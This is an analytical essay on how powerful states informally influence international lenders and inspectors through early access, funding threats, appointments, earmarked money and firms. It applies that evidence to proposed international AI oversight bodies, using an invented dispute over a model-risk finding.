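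They compared staff forecasts with what later happened, using three methods to allow for revisions to the statistics. These regressions, which do include country and year fixed effects, showed no consistent link between closeness to either power and over-optimistic growth forecasts. This matters because, as with Verania, raising the growth forecast would be the simplest way to improve a rating without a visible override.

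According to the abstract, countries aligned with the United States received more optimistic debt forecasts, but the tables give this little support. Only one of the six main estimates is significant, and only at the 10 percent level. The result for China is stronger. In two of the three methods, each unit of greater closeness to China in UN votes was associated with staff overestimating a country's future debt by an additional 11 to 12 percent of national income. A simpler test, which recorded only whether a forecast was too optimistic, gave results in the same direction with all three methods.

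An earlier study by Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland looked at the IMF's economic forecasts for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. The IMF forecast lower inflation for countries that voted with the United States in the General Assembly. It also did so for countries that owed it more money, which suggests a lender may shade its forecasts to protect its loans.

### Whether the bias faded after the 2010 vote reform

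Cheng and colleagues use a reform of IMF voting shares to argue that these patterns come from the shareholders' power. In December 2010 the IMF's Board of Governors approved a change that raised China's share of the votes by about 2.3 percentage points and cut the United States' share by 0.24 points. Cheng and colleagues reason that the bias should shrink after 2010 if it depends on votes, but continue if it comes from some unmeasured difference between countries. They conclude that most of the bias in the ratings disappeared after the reform.

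Their own figures do not support this. In the table, a positive coefficient means a worse rating.

| Measure | Coefficient before the reform | Change afterwards | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the United States | 1.003 | −0.511 | 0.571 |
| US aid | −0.272 | +0.047 | 0.070 |
| Distance from China | −0.845 | +0.175 | 0.584 |
| Chinese aid | 0.052 | +0.008 | 0.047 |

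None of the four changes is statistically significant. US aid, the most precisely estimated measure, kept more than four-fifths of its effect. The estimated effect of distance from the United States fell by half, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out either no fall or a complete disappearance. The earlier coefficients are significant at the 10 percent level or better, but this does not show that the later ones differ from them.

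The tone of the reports gives the argument more support. After 2010, the link between positive summaries and closeness to the United States in UN votes shrank from 0.913 to 0.147, a significant change. The corresponding link for China fell to about zero. On these figures the pattern faded, although Cheng and colleagues write that it reversed. The two measures based on aid showed no significant change. Some forecast results also changed after 2010, though this varied with the method.

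A larger problem is that the reform did not take effect until 26 January 2016 (IMF, *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective*, 2016), because the United States could block it and Congress did not agree to it until December 2015. For the first five of the fourteen years that the study counts as "after", the United States and China had the same votes as before. Lang and Presbitero's data end in January 2015, so all the favoritism they found also occurred under the old votes.

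A real change around 2010 could have had many other causes. The world economy was recovering from the financial crisis, Chinese lending was growing quickly, and in 2013 the institutions gave staff more flexibility in applying the limits. It would also be surprising if the United States had lost its influence over the ratings because its vote share fell by a quarter of a percentage point, since it kept its veto. A proper test would start in 2016 and check whether the ratings of countries close to China improved as China's votes rose.

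### Assessments of powerful members

Debt sustainability analyses of this kind cover only poor countries, so they can show whether staff are lenient toward a powerful state's friends but not toward the state itself. The IMF also reviews the economies of nearly all its members, including the largest, usually once a year. In a 2011 article, Marcel Fratzscher and Julien Reynaud studied the notices that the IMF publishes after these reviews, mainly those for emerging economies, and reported more favorable assessments for members with more political influence in the IMF.

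The best evidence on the United States itself comes from the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported in 2011 that the IMF had given few clear warnings between 2004 and 2007. IMF staff had praised American financial innovation and light regulation, and had encouraged some countries with more cautious banking systems to move in that direction. The IMF's regular exercise for spotting countries vulnerable to a crisis covered emerging economies and added rich ones only after the crisis had begun. The United States had not yet agreed to the detailed review of its financial system that many other members had accepted.

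The evaluators mainly blamed groupthink and a belief that large rich economies were unlikely to have a major crisis, and treated political constraints as a lesser factor. Some staff told them that IMF employees could not be frank with the largest shareholders because those governments own the institution. But the IMF was also reassuring about Iceland, which has almost no weight in the organization, shortly before its banks collapsed. A shared faith in modern finance can explain the misjudgments of both Iceland and the large economies, while fear of powerful members cannot explain the one about Iceland.

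The evidence of interference is more direct at the World Bank. Its annual *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments competed to move up. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate irregularities, reported that China had been due to fall from 78th place to 85th in the edition published in October 2017. Senior managers then pressed the team to look again, staff changed some of China's data, and China stayed 78th. At the time the Bank was asking its members for more capital and needed China's support.

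The investigators named Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, among those who had applied pressure. She rejected the findings. By then she was managing director of the IMF, whose board reviewed the case and said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The investigators also found improper changes to the data for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in a later edition. The Bank discontinued the report on the day it released the investigation.

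The dispute over Georgieva's role does not alter the main sequence of events, which the investigators reconstructed from documents and interviews. They found no evidence that Chinese officials had ordered the change. Managers appear to have made it because they wanted something from China, whose formal vote was far too small to secure its ranking. Such a change to one country's rank in one year would hardly affect the results of a regression across 190 economies.

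### Inspection and standards bodies

Statistical research on inspectors is scarce compared with research on lenders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is the obvious inspector to study. But it keeps most inspection results confidential, and no public formula shows what its inspectors should have concluded. Its board, made up of member states, has formally found only a handful of countries in breach of their safeguards agreements, among them Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. With so few cases, a regression could not separate the influence of politics on these findings from that of the seriousness of the breach.

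Researchers have to look for bias by comparing individual cases. In 2004 South Korea, a US ally, disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance. In 2005 it did formally find Iran in non-compliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's inspection department, has criticized the board for treating similar breaches differently. But Iran's hidden program was much larger and had lasted for many years, so the board could have reached both decisions without favoring an American ally. The board is also a political body that votes, so its decisions are weak evidence of whether the inspectors' own reports were biased.

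In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and several European countries about their influence on international product standards, which national standards bodies negotiate through private organizations in Geneva. American firms reported less success than the size of the US economy would suggest. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to the fact that European countries usually have one national standards body that can gather its firms' views early and present a single position, while the United States has many competing bodies. Since these are the firms' own accounts, they may reflect expectations as well as results. They suggest that a state's influence in technical work depends partly on how well it organizes its experts, which measures of alliance or UN voting would not capture.

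## How influence reaches decisions inside the organization

American firms did poorly in the standards bodies partly because no single organization presented their views early. The US government doesn't have this problem at the IMF and the World Bank, where its officials can affect decisions in several ways besides voting. Data on loans and ratings cannot separate these routes, so the evidence comes mostly from interviews, board transcripts, staff records and past disputes over money. The table ranks six routes by the strength of that evidence. A route ranks high if people saw it being used and there is some sign that it changed a decision.

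| Route | Who acts | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Officials of the leading state | Before and during loan negotiations | Participants described it in interviews |
| Threats to withhold money or leave | Governments and legislatures | When the organization needs money or support | Public record of successes and failures |
| Anticipation | The organization's staff | When they draft a proposal | Fits the lending data, but rarely visible |
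| Appointments | Governments that fill senior posts | Often years before a decision | Individuals matter, but the gain to their governments is unclear |
| Earmarked money | Donor governments | When staff plan their work | Clear effect on spending, little evidence on other decisions |
| Private firms | Banks and other companies, through their governments | Before and during negotiations | Firms benefit, but may not have caused the decision |

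### Early access to the negotiations

IMF staff and the borrowing government agree on a loan's terms before it reaches the executive board. Directors cannot amend the terms, and they almost always approve the loan unanimously.

Suppose Verania's program contains 12 conditions, and the director for a group of small European countries thinks one of them, a bank reform, is too weak. She can reject the whole package, which would leave Verania without money in a crisis, or approve it and complain. A US official who hears about the reform three weeks earlier can ask the mission chief, the IMF economist who leads the negotiations, to strengthen it while it is still a draft.

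Stone asked IMF officials about the confidential brief that sets how far negotiators may go and the confidential reports they write on the progress of the talks. All of them said that directors never receive either document, and the directors he interviewed had never asked for them. People in both groups thought the secrecy was necessary because a director who knew the staff's fallback position might pass it on to the borrower.

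US officials get around the secrecy rules by talking to the negotiators. The US director routinely interviewed mission chiefs before and after missions to Latin America, and senior Treasury officials were closely involved in the Mexican, Russian, Indonesian and South Korean negotiations. Stone concludes that the rules, which seem to shield the staff from governments, strengthen the one government that can get the information anyway. Consensus has a similar effect, because if the board approves whatever management proposes, a government that shapes the proposal has in practice shaped the decision.

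Other members could try the same thing, but few have the means. The IMF has its headquarters in Washington, and the US government has more diplomats and better information than its rivals. Stone compares the United States to a minority shareholder who controls a company because the other owners don't bother to take part. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, argues that smaller members accept great-power dominance in exchange for influence over their own loans.

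Stone's interviews are the best evidence for any of the routes, because the people involved described what happened themselves. They don't show how often a conversation changed a program, and a US director may question a mission chief simply to find out what is going on. The interviews are also dated, since Stone published them in 2008. US officials also disagree with one another. In 2001 the State Department and the National Security Council wanted the IMF to lend more to Argentina, while the Treasury was at first reluctant.

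The IMF could block this route by giving every director the same documents, but borrowers might then learn the minimum terms the staff would accept. A remedy with fewer drawbacks would be a register of all contacts between governments and mission chiefs, which the IMF could publish once a program ends. The register would not stop these contacts, but researchers could use it to check whether programs changed after them.

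### What large members say on the record

Some influence is easier to observe because it appears in board discussions. *Formal governance matters* (Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis, 2025) compiles all the comments that directors made in 3,111 board discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. Comments by the directors from the United States, Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom were related to their countries' trade and aid interests, and the five often referred to one another's views. When they favored market reforms in a country, its later IMF programs contained more conditions requiring them.

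In *Board games*, Forster, Kentikelenis and Seabrooke used the same discussions to study how each large member behaves. They counted a country as leading a debate if its representative was among the first five speakers and in the top fifth for length of comments. The United States spoke in 92 percent of the discussions and led 16 percent of them, while none of the other four large members led more than 6 percent. A former executive director told them that his or her office arranged its place in the speaking order and asked allies to speak first: "All of that was carefully crafted, it was not by chance."

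Forster and colleagues then compared programs by how the United States had behaved in the debates. When the United States led a debate, or let allies make its case and then endorsed them, the program had about five more binding conditions than other programs did. The average was 22 conditions, and the standard error implies a range of about three to seven for the difference.

The comparison uses debates and conditions from the same year, so it cannot show which came first. The United States may speak most about countries whose programs are already strict. Forster and colleagues found no difference between these countries and others in the ten years beforehand, but a crisis that began that year could have caused both the long speeches and the extra conditions. They also note that directors may be repeating in the boardroom what they have already settled in informal meetings.

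The direction of the effect is surprising because the studies of friends and Council members mostly associate American influence with fewer conditions. Both findings could be true if US officials use the boardroom to press for reforms they want everywhere and use private contacts to obtain exceptions. Stone's theory, in which the leading state overrides ordinary policy only occasionally, is consistent with both findings.

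In the same regressions, members of the Security Council had about 8 percent fewer binding conditions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval extends only to about 20 percent fewer, which raises doubt about the 30 percent reduction that Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland estimated. However, the two studies count conditions differently, and Forster and colleagues advise against interpreting their control variables, which include Council membership.

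The share of debates that the United States openly led fell from more than two-fifths in 1995 to under a tenth in 2015. Forster and colleagues connect this to the country's declining power, but they also suggest that large members may have responded to demands for transparency by moving some of their coordination out of the boardroom. If so, the transcripts would understate American influence more in later years than in earlier ones.

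### Threats to withhold money or leave

A state that pays a large part of an organization's budget can also threaten to stop paying. Such threats have most clearly succeeded in influencing an organization's general rules, rather than its treatment of a particular country.

In 1993 the US Congress made part of the American contribution to IDA depend on the World Bank becoming more open and allowing people harmed by its projects to complain to an independent body. That September the Bank's board created its Inspection Panel. Several directors had already proposed an inspection unit after protests over a dam in India, so the threat probably strengthened an existing proposal. In 1999 Congress offered to pay more than $900 million in overdue UN dues if the UN made specified changes, and the following year the General Assembly cut the US share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent.

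Members sometimes defy a threat to cut funding. US law barred funding for any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a full member, and everyone at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, knew this. In October 2011 its members still admitted Palestine, by 107 votes to 14. The United States stopped paying its contributions, which made up 22 percent of UNESCO's budget, and lost its vote there two years later.

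The second Trump administration has applied this kind of pressure much more widely. In February 2025 the president ordered a review of US membership in every international organization. In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the IMF and the World Bank spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues, and that the administration would work with them if they kept to their core missions. The administration also proposed giving IDA $3.2 billion, less than the $4 billion the previous administration had pledged. In June the World Bank lifted its long-standing ban on financing nuclear power, as the administration wanted. The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, had favored the change before Trump returned to office, so it may not have been a concession.

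In January 2026 Trump ordered US withdrawal from 66 international bodies, not including the IMF or the World Bank. That month the United States also left the World Health Organization (WHO). By then WHO had cut its planned budget by about a fifth, but its members had not given way on policy. In May 2025, after Washington gave notice of its withdrawal, they adopted a pandemic agreement that the administration opposed. A government that has decided to leave has little to bargain with. The administration supported the quota increase at the IMF, which suggests that it expected to have more influence there by remaining a member.

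Organizations differ in how exposed they are to members withholding money. The IMF pays its running costs mainly from what it earns on loans and investments, so a member cannot cut off its operating funds by withholding annual dues. IDA is more exposed because it regularly needs new money from donors. An organization can reduce its exposure with an endowment, a cap on any one member's share of the budget, or a long notice period during which a departing member still owes its dues. None of these would stop a state from lending on its own instead, as the United States did in Argentina.

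### Staff who guess what the leading state wants

US officials can influence a program without saying anything, because staff take possible objections into account. Suppose the mission chief for Verania values her preferred program at 10 points and a softer one, which she knows Washington would accept, at 7. If US officials object to her preferred program, management will drop it and she will get nothing. If she thinks the chance of an objection is 50 percent, her preferred program is worth only 5 points on average, so she proposes the softer one. If she thinks the chance is 20 percent, it is worth 8, so she proposes her preferred program.

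Clark and Dolan partly explain the World Bank's lighter conditions by suggesting that staff may adapt to American preferences without realizing it. They found no evidence that borrowers had traded favors for active US intervention.

The IMF's procedures allow the same behavior. Chwieroth (2012) notes in *The silent revolution* that staff can decline to submit a program if they expect the board to react badly. The board's nearly perfect record of approval could therefore mean that directors don't care what staff propose, or that staff propose only what the important directors will accept.

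The best-documented case is the World Bank managers' intervention over China's *Doing Business* ranking, but one case cannot show how common such influence is. A good test would compare programs staff drafted shortly before and after a change of US president. If staff anticipate American wishes, their drafts should change before the new officials have had time to contact anyone.

A contact register would not help when staff censor themselves for fear of displeasing a government, because there may be no contact to record. Publishing the staff's first proposal next to the final one would expose changes that management made later, but not what staff had already left out. Secure contracts would make staff less afraid. Allocation formulas leave them less to decide, although IDA's formula did not stop countries that voted with the United States from receiving more money.

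### Staff who have their own favorites

Staff can also favor a government because they trust it. Chwieroth collected data on the professional training of more than 300 IMF staff members and more than 1,000 officials from 44 developing countries. The IMF made larger loans where the two groups had similar training.

He argues that IMF economists believe their careers depend on negotiating large programs that succeed. A program is more likely to succeed if the government wants the same reforms. Staff have to judge for themselves whether a government will keep its promises, because no formula can predict this. They look for officials who learned economics as they did, often in American or British departments. If the government's negotiators are unsympathetic, staff may talk informally to like-minded people outside the official policymaking process. Stephen Nelson reached a similar conclusion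 in *Playing Favorites* (2014), his study of shared beliefs.

Shared training, like shared beliefs, could explain much of the evidence on friendship with the United States, but not the Council results, because a Council seat does not change a finance minister's education.

Chwieroth accepts that powerful states sometimes intervene through informal contacts, especially when a country matters to them, and reports evidence consistent with this. In his view, though, the staff write most programs themselves, particularly when large members disagree or trust the staff to share their goals.

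### Who gets the senior posts

A government can try to influence decisions years in advance by choosing the people who will make them. By well-known custom, certain governments choose who fills the top posts at the IMF and the World Bank. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes French control of the UN's peacekeeping department, American control of political affairs and Russian control of counter-terrorism, while the United Kingdom has kept the post of humanitarian chief.

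Chen and Zhang (2025), in *How Does the US Affect the Lending Decision Preferences*, offer the most direct evidence that senior staff posts matter for loans. They found that countries diplomatically aligned with the United States were more likely to get IMF loans, and that countries with closer economic ties to it tended to get larger ones. They attribute this partly to the senior officials whom the United States has placed in key positions. Borrowers could partly offset the effect by getting their own citizens into senior management.

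These findings agree with Barro and Lee's earlier result that countries with more nationals on the IMF's staff borrowed more. But a government that can place its citizens in senior posts may also be better at negotiating loans. By custom, an American has always held the IMF's second-highest post, so that post cannot explain why US influence would vary from year to year.

Individual officials seem to make a difference. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, matched the careers of 835 IMF mission chiefs to more than 15,000 loan conditions from 1980 to 2016. Mission chiefs handle several countries over a career, so researchers can separate the effect of the chief from that of the country. If two countries both got more privatization conditions under the same chief than under that chief's successors, the chief would be the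 likely cause. In a summary for Bocconi University, Kentikelenis writes that the ideological biases of individual officials play a significant role in the IMF's policies.

Management might still send its strictest negotiators to the countries with which it wants to be strict, in which case it decided how strict to be before negotiations began. If mission chiefs with different views do produce different programs, control over appointments is more valuable to governments, but no government is controlling the chiefs' work very closely.

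Copelovitch and Rickard (2021), in *Partisan technocrats*, found that the IMF required less liberalization of labor markets when its managing director was left of center. The IMF has had only twelve managing directors, so this comparison rests on few people. It also does not show that the governments that chose a left-of-center director wanted looser conditions.

*Who Runs the International System* (Novosad and Werker, 2014) studied which countries' citizens hold senior posts in the UN Secretariat, the organization's central staff. The most overrepresented countries were small, rich democracies such as the Nordic states. Democracy, spending on diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted how many senior posts a country held. The US share of influence had declined, but the Secretariat remained pro-American compared with the world as a whole.

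Counting officials by nationality measures where they come from, not what they do. The Nordic countries do well at getting senior UN posts, but few people believe they are among the most powerful countries there, which suggests that such posts don't reliably give governments control. The Nordic countries may do well because they supply good candidates and pay for the diplomacy that gets those candidates appointed.

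Open competition for senior posts would weaken this route, and so would a rule that no country may hold the same post twice in a row. An organization could also keep officials away from cases in which their own government has a strong interest, though for an American at the IMF those cases might include most large loans.

### Money with instructions attached

Donors can give an international organization money that it may spend only on a particular country, project or subject. The donor usually agrees the terms with the staff, and the governing board often has no vote on each contribution. In a 2013 article, Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods called the practice "Trojan multilateralism" because the money looks as if it belongs to everyone, but the donor still decides how to use it.

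Earmarked funding has reshaped WHO. Fixed dues, which its members control as a group, have in recent years covered less than a fifth of its budget. Most of the rest is voluntary money for purposes the donors chose. A 2008 study in *The Lancet* by David Stuckler and colleagues found that in 2006–07 roughly nine-tenths of the voluntary money went to infectious diseases, compared with about three-fifths of the regular budget, which dues fund. The donors' priorities therefore differed from those of the membership, and the donors provided more of the money.

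Earmarked money may add less to its intended purpose than the amount given. Suppose an agency planned to spend $10 million of its general funds in Verania, and the United States then gives it $15 million for Verania alone. If the agency keeps to its plan, Verania gets $25 million. If it moves its own $10 million elsewhere, Verania gets $15 million, only $5 million more than originally planned.

Researchers know much less about whether earmarked money affects decisions that the donor did not pay for. An agency that depends on one donor for half its projects might hesitate to criticize that donor, but an agency whose views are similar to the donor's would behave the same way.

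Some donors pay for staff as well as projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses "cost-free experts", whose governments pay their salaries, and rich countries can afford to offer more of them. This gives those governments better knowledge of the agency's work, though it does not prove that the experts favor them.

Members can limit donors' influence by capping the share of the budget that donors may earmark, having donors pay into a common pool, or paying higher fixed dues. In 2022, WHO's members agreed to work toward covering half of its core budget from fixed dues. Governments dislike these remedies because they lose control of the money, and an organization that refuses earmarked gifts may end up with less funding.

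### Banks and other firms

Private companies usually have no seat in international organizations, so they need a government to act for them. Top US economic officials often come from investment banks and join bank boards after they leave office, and the IMF sometimes needs banks to keep lending to a country in crisis. Dang and Stone, in *Multinational Banks and IMF Conditionality*, examined whether American firms gain from these ties. They could not observe lobbying, so they studied where large multinational firms bought or merged with other companies between 1989 and 2010.

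If an IMF program included at least one condition on banks or finance, US firms made about 29 percent more financial acquisitions in that country. Programs in general had almost no effect on US acquisitions, and financial conditions had a much weaker effect on firms from other countries. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because one model gave a coefficient of 0.835, which would mean more than twice as many deals.

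Dang and Stone found that firm size did not explain why American firms responded more than others. Large US firms were more willing to invest in countries with financial conditions than large firms from elsewhere. The study also identified eight firms, four American and four European, that clearly responded to the conditions. All eight lobbied in the United States, the American ones substantially more.

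South Korea is the main example. In 1997 the IMF imposed the financial conditions that the United States wanted, and a small number of US and European firms then bought profitable stakes in leading Korean financial companies.

Dang and Stone caution that this does not establish that the firms influenced the IMF. A bank can profit from a reform it never asked for, as Stone's theory of informal governance would lead us to expect.

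Another possible explanation does not involve influence. The IMF asks for bank reform mostly when a country's banks are in trouble, and banks in trouble are cheap. Low prices alone should have attracted buyers from every rich country, but not all of them had money at the time. Japanese banks were in crisis in the late 1990s, which left more of the bargains in Asia to Americans and Europeans.

An organization could publish its meetings with companies and make staff wait before joining a firm affected by their work. Neither rule would cover a bank's meetings with its own country's finance ministry, where most of the lobbying probably takes place.

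## Which channels would carry over to an international AI body

No worldwide organization yet inspects AI developers or licenses their models, so researchers have no decisions to analyze. Any claim about how governments would influence such a body must be inferred from the evidence on international lenders and from the powers the body's founding rules would give it.

### What exists and what people propose

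The UN already has a body that assesses AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's risks and benefits. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel cannot demand evidence from companies, and its reports do not bind governments. The UN also launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country can take part, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a survey of current proposals.

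The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, but not to create an organization. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times (2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

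Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

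Many other governments want more than a dialogue. In September, Finland and Norway led a declaration, backed by more than 30 countries, urging governments to explore whether AI needs a new institution. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since called for a framework with independent oversight by 2027 (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only AI companies that accept mandatory testing and audits (summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026).

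The political scientist Robert Trager sees little hope for now of a binding US–Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes a new international body to set AI standards (Trager 2026, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article).

Two older documents describe possible bodies in enough detail to examine. The first is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used, and would require approval for training with more than 10²². Governments would move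 every group of more than 16 high-end AI chips into sites open to inspectors.

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

The second document, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes certifying countries instead of inspecting companies. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for national regulators and judge whether each country met them, much as the UN's aviation agency audits countries on air safety. Members would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. National regulators would inspect their own countries' companies, which would keep most technical secrets within each country. Smaller countries could ask the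 organization to monitor companies for them.

A fourth possibility is a joint laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle physics center, whose members pool money for equipment that none would build alone. Trager and colleagues mention two versions. One would centralize the development of advanced AI to reduce risky competition, and the other would study only safety. They do not propose a charter for either, so any analysis of the laboratory is more speculative than analysis of the other possibilities.

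### What each channel would need

The table lists seven channels of influence and shows whether each body would have what each channel needs. The entries are inferences from the panel's rules and the two proposals and, for the laboratory, from how shared research facilities usually work.

| Channel | What it needs | UN scientific panel | Inspectorate (MIRI draft) | Certifier of countries | Joint laboratory |
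|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to hand out | Something countries want that the body can grant | Almost none | Approval for training and for chip shipments | Access to members' markets and chips | Computing time and access to models |
| Room for judgment | Decisions that no formula settles | Wide, in choosing and describing evidence | Wide, in exemptions and approved methods | Wide, in judging regulators | Moderate, in choosing projects |
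| Elected seats with scarce votes | Temporary members and close votes | Little, since members are experts | None at first | Likely | Depends on its charter |
| Restricted information | Some governments know more than others | Little inside the panel, but companies hold the evidence | The two council members know most | Powerful states may brief the head privately | Likely, if the research is sensitive |
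| Appointments | Governments choose senior people | The Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list | The two council members choose the head | The board chooses the staff | Founders would probably share out posts |
| Donor money | Earmarked gifts, or only a few payers | Possible | Two governments pay for everything | Undecided | Whoever supplies the chips |
| Exit threats | The body needs the state more than the reverse | Weak | Very strong | Strong for large markets | Strong for the supplier of chips |

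**Benefits.** In the lending studies, the benefit was a loan. With an AI body, it would mostly be computing power, which governments can already grant on their own. Head Topics' news digest *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November 2026 the United States began to require licenses for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempting US-based companies. The stated aim was to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centers abroad. But licensing also lets officials favor some countries over others without involving an international body, much as they can with US aid.

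An AI body would add a less visible way to do this only if it itself handed something out. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips. It could clear a shipment to Verania in two weeks and keep Kaldoria waiting for six months. The World Bank seems to favor friends of the United States in a similar way, by preparing their projects faster.

**Judgment.** Staff who rate poor countries' debt can override a published formula. An AI body's staff would probably have more discretion, because scientists still disagree about what model tests prove. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could exempt activities that its head considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology, and could allow training above the general limit. Trager and colleagues suggest judging regulators by results. Their example is the Financial Action Task Force,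 an intergovernmental group that assesses countries against 11 outcomes on money laundering and terrorist finance, and publicly lists those whose measures are weak. Honest assessors could disagree about how effective a regulator is.

**Information and appointments.** Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, which uses intelligence from governments but has to protect their sources. According to research they cite by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, governments brief the agency's director general in private, and powerful states make sure during the selection that they trust the person who gets the job. A government that helps choose the head may therefore also gain a private way to influence what the head believes.

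The MIRI draft would make the imbalance explicit. The technical body would pass information about declared training runs to the United States and China, and the council would decide which other governments could see sensitive material. The council would also appoint the head for a four-year term, renewable once. Because the council decides by consensus, neither country could dismiss the head alone, but either could block a second term, which would give a head who wanted one a reason to please both.

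**Money and exit.** The MIRI draft would fund the technical body through compulsory contributions, which would prevent earmarking, but only council members would pay. If the United States and China split the cost equally, either could remove half the budget by withholding its share. UNESCO lost 22 percent of its budget when the United States stopped paying. Either country could also end the treaty in practice by leaving, since the treaty's main purpose is to assure each that the other has stopped the AI development it prohibits.

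The UN panel is the least exposed to informal influence. Its members could write their report without the United States, which opposed their appointment. But the panel also has the least power to offer or refuse anything, so governments have little reason to influence it beyond the wording of its reports.

### A disputed finding

Suppose an AI body has an 11-member council. The United States and China have permanent seats without a veto, and about a hundred member countries elect the other nine for two-year terms. The body's staff test whether new models can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. A model exceeds the risk threshold if it completes at least half of 60 test tasks. If seven council members confirm the finding, all member countries must keep the model off their markets until the company adds safeguards.

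An American company's new model completes 33 tasks, or 55 percent. China supports the finding and the United States opposes it. Six elected members would support it and three would oppose it, so it would pass by seven votes to four.

The United States needs to change one vote. Verania is one of the six supporters, and its universities are waiting for a US license to buy 5,000 AI chips. Verania would pay about $156 million for the chips at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give. The US government would spend nothing by granting the license, but it would give up some control over where the chips go. A US official suggests that the license could come through next week, and Verania changes sides. The finding now has only six votes and fails.

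China could respond by offering computing time in its own data centers to Kaldoria, one of the three opponents. If Kaldoria changes sides, the finding passes. The two powers might then end up bidding against each other for votes. If the nine elected members were equally likely to vote either way, each would cast the deciding vote about 22 percent of the time, which is how often exactly five of the other eight would support the finding. This gives both powers a strong reason to cultivate every elected member before a dispute arises, as the IMF's large shareholders may do with members of the Security Council.

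Verania's vote alone would not prove that someone had bought it, because Verania could have voted the same way for other reasons. Given random variation in a 60-task test, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 68 percent, so Verania could reasonably say that the test does not show that the model is dangerous. It might also have its own reasons to want cheap access to the model.

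The United States might not need to change any votes, because the staff decide whether partial successes count, how much time the model gets, and how hard to try to bring out its abilities. If they reclassify four borderline successes as failures, the score falls to 29 tasks, or 48 percent, and the council has nothing to vote on. As at the IMF, US influence could reach the staff in two ways. A US official who sees the draft three weeks early need only persuade the lead tester, perhaps with a respectable technical argument. The tester might also choose the stricter count unprompted because she expects trouble with Washington.

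If both permanent members instead have a veto, as in the MIRI draft, the United States could use this formal power to block the finding openly, and elected members' votes would not be worth buying. A veto can therefore make an organization look less corrupt, because no one buys votes, while giving a powerful state more control over the decision.

### Judging the leading states and their companies

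In the invented case, the United States is defending its own company, whereas nearly all the lending studies measure favors to other countries.

The closest evidence comes from the few cases in which an organization had to assess a powerful member. For example, the IMF took a reassuring view of American finance before the 2008 crisis, and World Bank managers protected China's *Doing Business* ranking. Neither case involved a proven order from the government concerned. If these cases are a guide, a leading state's companies would benefit mainly from staff caution and shared assumptions, but two cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

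A borrower also has a strong reason to disclose its finances, because it needs the money. An AI company in the United States needs nothing from an international assessor unless the assessor controls something valuable, such as access to foreign markets. Regroup Playbook reports that leading AI companies have begun to give independent evaluators the same access to models as their own staff have. If that access is voluntary, the companies can withdraw it, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh finding might get less access next time. Companies could therefore influence findings directly, whereas at the IMF they usually need to go through a government.

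An AI body would also face higher stakes and more frequent disputes. In Stone's theory of informal governance, other members tolerate the leading state's overrides because they are rare. Suppose the United States gains 10 points a year from membership in the AI body and loses 40 each time the body restricts a leading American model. With one restriction every ten years, it would lose an average of 4 points a year and would stay without special treatment.

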